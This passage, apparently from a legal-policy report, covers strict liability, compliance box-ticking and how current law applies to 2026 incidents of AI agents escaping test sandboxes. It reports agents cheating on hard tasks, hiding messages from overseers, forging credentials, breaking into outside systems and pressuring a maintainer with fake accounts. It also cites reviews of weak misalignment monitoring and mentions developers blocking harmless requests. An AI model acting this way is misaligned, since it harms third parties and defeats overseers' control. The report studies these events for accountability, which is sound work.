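The case for a safety benefit is therefore indirect. Strict liability almost certainly makes convictions easier, which should make an inspector's threats more credible, and there is reasonable support for the claim that inspections backed by credible threats reduce injuries. But nobody has measured how much credibility a regulator would lose if it had to prove negligence, or if every defendant could plead reasonable care.

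A good test would compare two groups of similar firms with the same safety duties, inspectors and maximum fines, where prosecutors had to prove fault in only one group. It would count injuries from hospital records, because firms that fear prosecution might underreport accidents.

Past legal changes allow rough comparisons. Sault Ste. Marie gave many Canadian defendants a reasonable-care defence in 1978, but some statutes already had one, so researchers could compare accident trends under the two sets of offences. In Australia, New South Wales and Queensland changed their workplace laws in 2012 so that prosecutors had to prove that further precautions were reasonably practicable. Previously, employers had to prove that they were not. Victoria, where prosecutors already carried that burden, kept its own Act. Comparing accident trends across these states would be imperfect because penalties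 and other rules changed at the same time, and nobody appears to have done it.

Australia's newer workplace manslaughter laws require proof of negligence or recklessness, so studying them could show whether heavier punishment for serious fault saves lives, but not whether strict liability does. No published evaluation appears to have measured their effect on deaths, and doing so would be difficult. In a state with 50 workplace deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about seven. Researchers would need roughly 15 years of figures from both before and after the law to detect a 10% fall.

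The Law Reform Commission of Canada came closest to addressing this question when it asked officials what would happen if the law took account of fault. Those responsible for food and advertising said that enforcement would become impossible, because defendants could always produce evidence of care, rigged if necessary. Weights and measures officials were less worried. The commission replied that Parliament had been adding due-diligence defences to more and more statutes since 1968, and nobody had claimed that those statutes were unenforceable. Six years without such complaints is weak evidence, and it concerns convictions more than safety, but the officials had offered no evidence for their view.

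Canada's advertising law also provides a crude before-and-after comparison. The 1914 offence applied to anyone who "knowingly" published a misleading advertisement. Parliament removed that word in 1931, and from 1935 only those who published other people's advertisements could plead good faith. Yet prosecutions remained rare, because the police had little expertise in advertising and preferred to pursue ordinary fraud. The commission's researchers knew of only one reported case from before 1969. That year Parliament moved the offence into competition law, under a specialist branch of the federal government, and by 1974 the branch had 65 prosecutions on file.

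## When does liability produce paperwork instead of safety?

The Canadian food officials feared that defendants would rig their evidence of care. Honest precautions that don't improve safety are probably more common than rigged evidence. A company can keep every record a court might want, and believe those records are useful, while its machines stay as dangerous as before.

Box-ticking is work that lets a company show it complied but has little effect on the risk. To identify it, researchers need to know what the work cost and how much harm occurred with and without it. The amount of paperwork is a poor guide to whether work is box-ticking. Accidents with power presses in Britain roughly halved after the introduction of rules that required certificates for the machines. A medical scan produces hardly any paperwork, but it is box-ticking if the doctor orders it only in case the patient sues.

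Some harms are too rare for their numbers to show whether a company's safety work prevents them. The next best evidence is whether that work has ever changed a decision. If a company has written 40 risk assessments and has never delayed, altered or cancelled a plan because of one, either all 40 plans were sound or the assessments were box-ticking.

### Courts judge what they can see

A company that pleads reasonable procedures as a defence must show a court how it was run at the time, often years earlier. It can easily produce policies, training records and minutes, but the court will find it much harder to tell whether anyone took them seriously.

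In fields including pollution, securities and health care, American law reduces or removes the liability of organisations with "effective" compliance structures. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they do not. If courts cannot tell a working programme from one that exists only for show, a company has good reason to choose whichever is cheaper.

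The best evidence on how judges treat such programmes comes from employment discrimination. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It describes how employers adopt grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which people inside the organisation come to see as signs of fair treatment, and how lawyers and then judges adopt the same view. Over the period, judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had a policy. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) likewise found that judges relied on these policies and procedures without meaningfully examining them.

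Neither study shows how many of the employers had discriminated, and some of the grievance procedures may have worked well. But *When Organizations Rule* also found that judges deferred most when the plaintiff had little clout and the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. A dispute over whether a frontier AI developer had a sound safety culture would also depend on something nobody could observe directly, although a state prosecutor would have more clout than most employees.

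### Measured work crowds out the rest

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can backfire when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a safety engineer has 40 hours a week to complete required test reports and look for dangers nobody has thought of. Her manager can count the reports but cannot tell a thorough search from a lazy one. If a late report could deprive the company of its defence in court, she will finish the reports first and search for new dangers in whatever time is left.

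One result is "safety clutter", a term Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues used in 2018 for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. It builds up when two forms cover the same hazard, when a rule written for dangerous jobs spreads to harmless ones, or when a procedure goes into more detail than the job needs. A manager can easily add a form after an accident, but removing one is harder because whoever removes it will take the blame if something later goes wrong. Rae, Provan and colleagues explain well why clutter accumulates, but they do not measure how many injuries it causes.

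The Nimrod Review of 2009 traced a disaster to this kind of paperwork. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document setting out the argument and evidence that a system is safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it for the Ministry of Defence.

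Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

This document was written because military safety rules and a contract required it, not because anyone feared prosecution, so box-ticking can occur without any threat of punishment. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, rename them "risk cases", and ensure that the people who operated the aircraft would understand and use them.

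### Banks that cry wolf

Employees and companies can also protect themselves by reporting everything. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the authorities fine banks for missing a case but never for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its staff correctly judge 90% of each kind, so they suspect 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones.

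| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering transfers among them | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transfers its staff suspect | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Every transfer | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If the bank reports every transfer, an investigator who picks a report at random has a 1% chance of finding laundering, which is the same as picking from all transfers with no reports at all. The bank will nevertheless report a transfer that looks innocent if

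p × i × F > c

where p is the chance that such a transfer is laundering after all, i is the chance that the authorities would discover this without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. In the example, p is 10 in 8,920. If i is 5% and a report costs $50, any fine above $892,000 makes it cheaper to report everything.

In Takáts's model, fines therefore help up to a point. With no fine, the bank has no reason to monitor its customers. A moderate fine makes it report the transfers it really suspects. If the fine is so high that the bank reports everything, prosecutions fall to the same level as with no fine, and the bank has wasted money on monitoring and reports.

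American data partly fit this prediction. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for missing reports in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions thought the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Filings kept increasing, reaching about 840,000 in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao et al., 2022).

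The timing fits this explanation poorly, however, because prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN issued its first fines, though fines of all kinds for money laundering had risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Investigators may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence of defensive filing than the national totals are.

### Doctors who test too much or refuse to treat

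Research on defensive medicine comes closer to isolating the effect of liability. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes a positive form, in which doctors order extra tests and procedures to protect themselves, from a negative form, in which they refuse to perform risky ones.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, where active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base but can sue if treated at a civilian hospital. Their dependants and military retirees can sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber compared the care active-duty patients received in the two settings, using the other patients to account for ordinary differences between them. They also examined what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue.

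Both methods gave about the same answer. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who could not sue and did 22% less diagnostic testing on them. The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, and much of the extra testing therefore fits the definition of box-ticking. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive". Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, and a doctor paid for each test might react differently to the threat of a lawsuit.

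Liability can also make doctors do less. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* reports a second study by the same researchers, in which doctors immune from lawsuits performed about 4% more caesarean sections. A frontier AI developer worried about prosecution might similarly block harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Findings from other settings are less consistent. Most studies compare American states before and after they restricted malpractice suits, and *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* describes their results as mixed. It cites an estimate that defensive medicine costs the country $55 billion a year. That is a small share of American health spending, so liability seems to distort medical decisions without dominating them.

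### When required procedures work

Pressure from regulators can produce useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data on Italian banks to compare changes in reporting after inspections with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities took action after the visit, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is better evidence than the American national totals because it compares individual banks over time. It suggests that regulators can get more information by inspecting banks, but it does not show that large fines alone would have the same result.

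The same procedure can succeed in one place and do little in another. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world after staff began using a short safety checklist. Ontario later made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths in 101 Ontario hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. Ontario had less room to improve because its death rate was already lower. But a hospital can also report that staff completed the checklist when they rushed through it without listening to each other.

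*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation can both make AI development safer and reduce the developer's liability. American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, even if the industry usually does less. In 1932, for example, a court found the owners of a tugboat at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues infer that even a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could become the benchmark in court. A developer could show that it met the standard with records of what its models can do, which risks it accepted and why. Auditors could use the same records to check its decisions, as they do for aircraft software, whose developers must document each stage of their work.

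Kierans and colleagues support this with examples from nuclear power, aviation, health care and computer security, but they do not measure how much documentation contributed to safety in any of them. Nuclear plants and aircraft makers also face inspectors and licensing, which may explain more of their safety record. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance documents can reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Krawiec would see this as the problem, because the documents may reduce liability whether or not they reduce risk. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They warn against "checkbox compliance" and describe how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster.

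### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Frontier AI developers already publish documents much like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Its numbered claims include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's monitoring and security would probably limit the harm from any that had.

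METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

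The doubt about detection matters most for box-ticking. If a dangerous model and a safe one would produce much the same report, the report gives nobody a reason to hold back the dangerous one. A court that accepted it as proof of diligence would make the mistake that Edelman and colleagues found among judges in discrimination cases. A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities will get weaker with each more capable model, however many pages the company adds about its safeguards.

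The report was more than a paper exercise, though, unlike the Nimrod safety case. It has a section on its own limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through several unflattering disclosures. One is an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which a company that only wanted to look compliant would have left out.

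Outside review also seems to have had some effect. METR (2026) found that the section on AI systems automating research in an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned to revise it. That changed the document, but there is no evidence that the review altered how Anthropic trained or used a model.

Outsiders can check only what a company lets them see and publish. METR's October review was "relatively lightweight", relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and was subject to a veto that the company did not use. METR had much more access for a second assessment in November, so it could test the company's conclusion better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models available in July had plausibly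 crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers therefore still could not test METR's conclusion.

Anthropic prepares these reports under its own safety policy. If prosecutors could use them to obtain a conviction, its lawyers would have a strong reason to remove the embarrassing parts. A company that the state can punish for breaking its written commitments also has good reason to commit to less, and Anthropic may already have done so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the company wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its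 voluntary policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

### The argument over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a list of safeguards, including computer security, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. While the bill was still in the legislature, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, criticised its approach in a commentary on the Institute for Law and AI's website. The governor later vetoed the bill.

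In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) supported the bill's safeguards but thought that nobody yet knew how to make frontier AI safe, so no list of precautions could be enough. A developer would have been liable under the bill only if the state could prove that the developer had fallen short, which would be very hard where nobody had yet thought of a better method. Weil wanted developers to ask how to make their systems safe, not "what boxes they have to check" to stop the attorney general winning a case. He proposed making them pay for the harm their systems caused, even if they had followed every rule.

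This is an argument for strict liability in tort, not for a criminal offence. An absolute-liability crime would give developers a similar incentive to look for better precautions, but courts would also convict careful developers. Adding a due-diligence defence would protect careful developers, but it would again give developers a reason to produce paperwork as evidence of diligence.

Weil's argument is strong for common harms that a developer can afford to pay for, but a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Weil therefore proposed compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages after smaller accidents that showed a disaster had been reasonably likely. To set those damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, relying mainly on the developer's own tests and records. Liability for outcomes could therefore make documents much less important,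 but courts would still need them.

### What makes box-ticking more or less likely

The most important condition is probably how soon someone can check a safety document against actual events. Britain had hundreds of power-press accidents a year, enough to show within a few years whether the new rules were working. The Nimrod's engineers could learn very little from its 30 years in service about whether its safety case was sound. Documents about AI agents that break into computers should be easier to test than those about catastrophe, because intrusions happen more often and leave traces.

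Box-ticking is also more likely if a document can remove liability completely, and if a judge with no technical help decides whether the document is good enough. It is less likely if inspectors can watch the work, question the staff who do it and repeat some of the tests. Inspectors need not visit often, but they need access to the systems as well as the files.

Fining people only for what they fail to report also encourages them to report everything. Takáts suggests moderate fines, a small fee for each report and a period free of fines for banks that report well. A fee would probably be a mistake for serious AI incidents. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could read all their reports, and missing one real warning could be far worse than reading a hundred false ones. If the same duty covered every minor fault in every AI product, the regulator could soon receive too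 many reports to find the important ones, as happened with the banks.

A manager who is personally liable but spends her company's money has reason to take excessive precautions, just as a doctor has reason to order too many scans when an insurer pays. Managers at AI companies would have even more reason to do so if the law punished them for missing paperwork as well as for ignoring dangers.

Finally, a risk assessment is more useful if the people writing it finish before the decision to go ahead and can stop the project. A court could ask a developer when it ran its tests, which results would have delayed deployment, and when, if ever, a bad result did delay it. A developer could still choose easy tests, but it would struggle more to satisfy the court with a file written after it had decided to deploy.

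## What can existing law do when an AI system causes harm?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations unconnected to the agents' work. Nobody at the companies responsible appears to have told the agents to do this. The developers have published fairly detailed accounts of most of the incidents, which makes it possible to test current law against real facts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

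In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

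The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so the intrusion seems to have begun as an attempt to cheat on tasks that were too hard.

The company's technical report also sets out what its staff knew.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had |
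| 27 June | An alert led responders to a running test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Tests resumed after repairs |
| 19 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and then told the public |

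According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July compromise did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The repairs closed the weaknesses staff knew about, but the agents found a new one on 8 July. OpenAI therefore had several warnings that its agents were getting past their controls, but its account does not indicate that anyone knew they had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after they first got into its production systems.

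Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated separately, but OpenAI limited their access and kept the final say over publication, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, which the company had not disclosed.

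### Anthropic, Meta and a British government test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment.

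The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued after noting in its written reasoning that the system was real. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was outside the exercise. Anthropic did not know about these intrusions until late July, but it accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented them.

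Meta later disclosed that a misconfigured test had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press).

In another July test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Any law on unsafe deployment would have to settle whether Anthropic, as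 developer, or the institute, as tester, had deployed the model here.

### When the Medicare breach happened

An OpenAI agent also got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test.

Some news reports date the breach to June and others to September because the agent entered the portal in June and OpenAI reported it in September. The access occurred between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It was still 18 June in California, which may explain why the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave 18 June as the date. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. On 10 September the company emailed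 a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

The agent retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI recorded the breach internally four weeks before it sent its email. That delay is harder to excuse than the breach itself, because people at the company already knew what had happened.

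### Why American hacking law needs a guilty human

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. On the published facts, no human at OpenAI had that knowledge while the agents were inside Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not use the current Act to bring a charge.

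Some lawyers see recklessness as a way round this. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out that one part of the Act punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a model trained to attack software, with its safeguards off and some internet access, could amount to disregarding a known risk.

However, recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage. The prosecutor must first prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A neighbouring offence requires no fault about the damage, so the Act already contains some strict liability, but that offence also requires intentional access. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In United States v. Morris (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program did far more damage than he expected. But he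 had written the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built its sandbox to keep its agents out of them.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance, because after three or four, developers know what their agents can do. This argument is persuasive about carelessness but less so about intention, since a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular server. The case against a company would be much stronger if it carried on a test after learning that its agent was inside a stranger's system.

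Victims can sue under the Act, but only for loss caused by a violation of it, so they face much the same problem. Australian federal law is similar, since its basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires an intention to cause the access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. A court may attribute intention to a company whose culture tolerated breaches, which would help in prosecuting a careless developer. But the Criminal Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, agents and officers, and a software agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

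Even an uncertain risk of prosecution affects what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards before making it, including the risks, the containment measures and who approved them, because such a record can help defeat a claim of recklessness. This practice makes tests safer only if a company can still call off a test because of the risks it has recorded.

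### Treating a company's AI as its employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the summer's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Mihailis Diamantis, another American law professor, has proposed that the law make roughly that substitution. Under his "Labor Model", which Brady outlines in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a court would treat an AI system as a company's employee if the company had substantial control over it and received substantial benefit from it. The company could then be criminally liable for the AI's actions, as it already can be for a human employee's, even when the employee disobeyed orders.

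OpenAI would probably meet both of Diamantis's conditions, because it trained the agents, ran them and could stop them, and it wanted the results of the test. A guilty mind would be harder to establish. In its reasoning during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written those words, they would be strong evidence of knowledge. A court would have to decide whether text that a model generates while working on a task can also be evidence of knowledge.

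An employee who honestly thinks that a real server is part of a training exercise does not knowingly break into it. If the same rule applied to Claude, Anthropic would, oddly, have a defence in some of the runs in its incidents because it had given the model false information. The employee model would also discourage developers from monitoring their agents, as Arlen identified, since a record of an agent's reasoning could be used to convict its developer.

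Brady objects that calling an AI a rogue employee stretches the doctrine too far, because an AI does not intend to benefit its company in the way an employee might, and its conduct is inseparable from the system the company designed. She would treat AI as part of the company and count what it "knows" towards the company's knowledge. A court would then not have to decide whether an AI is an employee, but it would still have to work out what the AI knows. Diamantis's proposal would fit more easily with an offence that required no mens rea, because the court would need to attribute only the agent's act to the company.

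### Strict duties to publish and report

Statutes written for AI, by contrast, mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents, with civil or administrative fines if they fail to do so.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission fines since 2 August 2026 |
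| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model; report serious incidents |
| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Fault required for a fine | None stated for failing to publish, report or follow the framework | Follows California's approach | Intention or negligence |
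| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines in the table apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

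California already imposes a form of strict liability on frontier AI developers, because the attorney general does not have to prove that a company missed the 15-day deadline intentionally or carelessly. However, a developer is not penalised for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

But these strict duties cover documents and procedures, and none of them prohibits a developer's agent from breaking into someone else's computer. If a developer publishes its framework, follows it and files its reports on time, it faces no penalty under SB 53 when its agent gets into a hospital's network. The duty to follow the framework comes closest to regulating safety directly, but its content depends on what the company chose to promise.

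California's maximum fine is also small for large developers. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1 million for a violation there, compared with up to $1.5 billion under the EU's AI Act.

### Why the intrusions may not have been reportable

Of the three American state laws, only California's was in force when the 2026 intrusions occurred. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

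- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

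Nobody appears to have died or been injured in any of the intrusions, and no published account suggests losses near $1 billion, so the remaining ground is deception. OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names and forged credentials, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". A regulator could argue that this was deception and that it revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI could argue that its agents were evading technical barriers to reach an answer, not deceiving the company. The definition also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but this exclusion helps OpenAI less because its test was meant to measure whether models could attack software inside the sandbox, not whether they would get out. Anthropic has an easier case because its models used an open connection that they had been told did not exist, which involved no deception of Anthropic.

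*Media Monitor* reports MIT Technology Review's conclusion that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose. That seems right for the Medicare breach and plausible, but less certain, for Hugging Face because of the deception clause. The thresholds exclude the smaller incidents that could help a regulator anticipate a larger one.

### Negligence under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if it broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". These fines therefore require fault and are not strict liability, but the standard is far easier to meet than the one in American hacking law. EU data protection law has a similar requirement, and the EU's highest court held in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) that a regulator can fine a company under that law without identifying the individual responsible.

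The Commission could point out that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had compromised an internal service, and that Anthropic did not check that its test environment was cut off from the internet. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed every weakness it knew of and that nobody had known about the next one. The Commission would then have to show that a careful developer would have expected its agents to find another way out, or would have watched them closely enough to notice within days.

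The Commission must show that the Act applies before it turns to negligence. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been on the market. OpenAI meant to test it in a sandbox, but the test extended into the real world. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. On a narrow reading, developers would have the fewest duties before they place a model on the market, when they know least about what it can do.

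Timing also complicates enforcement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute explains that the duties on developers took effect a year before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The known intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during that year. The companies will probably dispute any fine for conduct before August 2026, but the Commission can still demand information and examine how they manage the same risks now.

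### Where the investigations stand

The Commission has not opened a formal investigation. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches, and in early December it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January and said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test the exemption directly.

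The Australian government said in September that its inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November it accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations, which included considering compulsory incident reports and a new offence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the inquiry's findings, so its view on whether existing offences cover the breach is not public.

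American authorities have mostly asked for information. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, had suggested it would focus on people who build models to commit crimes. That focus would exclude every incident described here. An executive order signed in June directs prosecutors to prioritize illegal hacking with AI, but it cannot remove the need to prove intent. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Tucker, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

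Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry, and a group of House Democrats has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. California, and separately a group of states including Alabama and Montana, have demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Those laws target companies that mislead their customers. They could apply if OpenAI had made false claims about its safety, but they fit poorly where the victim was another business that had bought nothing from OpenAI.

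A negligence suit would fit the facts better. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability in tort, told MIT Technology Review that Hugging Face could plausibly argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and monitored its agents more closely. Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. European businesses may get less help from special legislation, because the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's new product liability rules impose liability without fault for software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals.

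A civil claim also depends on a victim willing to bring it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime, but by late September the company had decided not to sue, citing a lack of resources. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

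## What criminal offences have been proposed for AI companies?

Existing hacking law is hard to apply to the 2026 intrusions because no human intended an agent to break in. Politicians and lawyers have suggested new offences that could punish a company for failing to prevent harm by its AI, require only recklessness for a conviction, or treat the AI as an accomplice whose acts count against the company. The proposals differ most in how they would treat a careful developer.

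### Australia considers a failure-to-prevent offence

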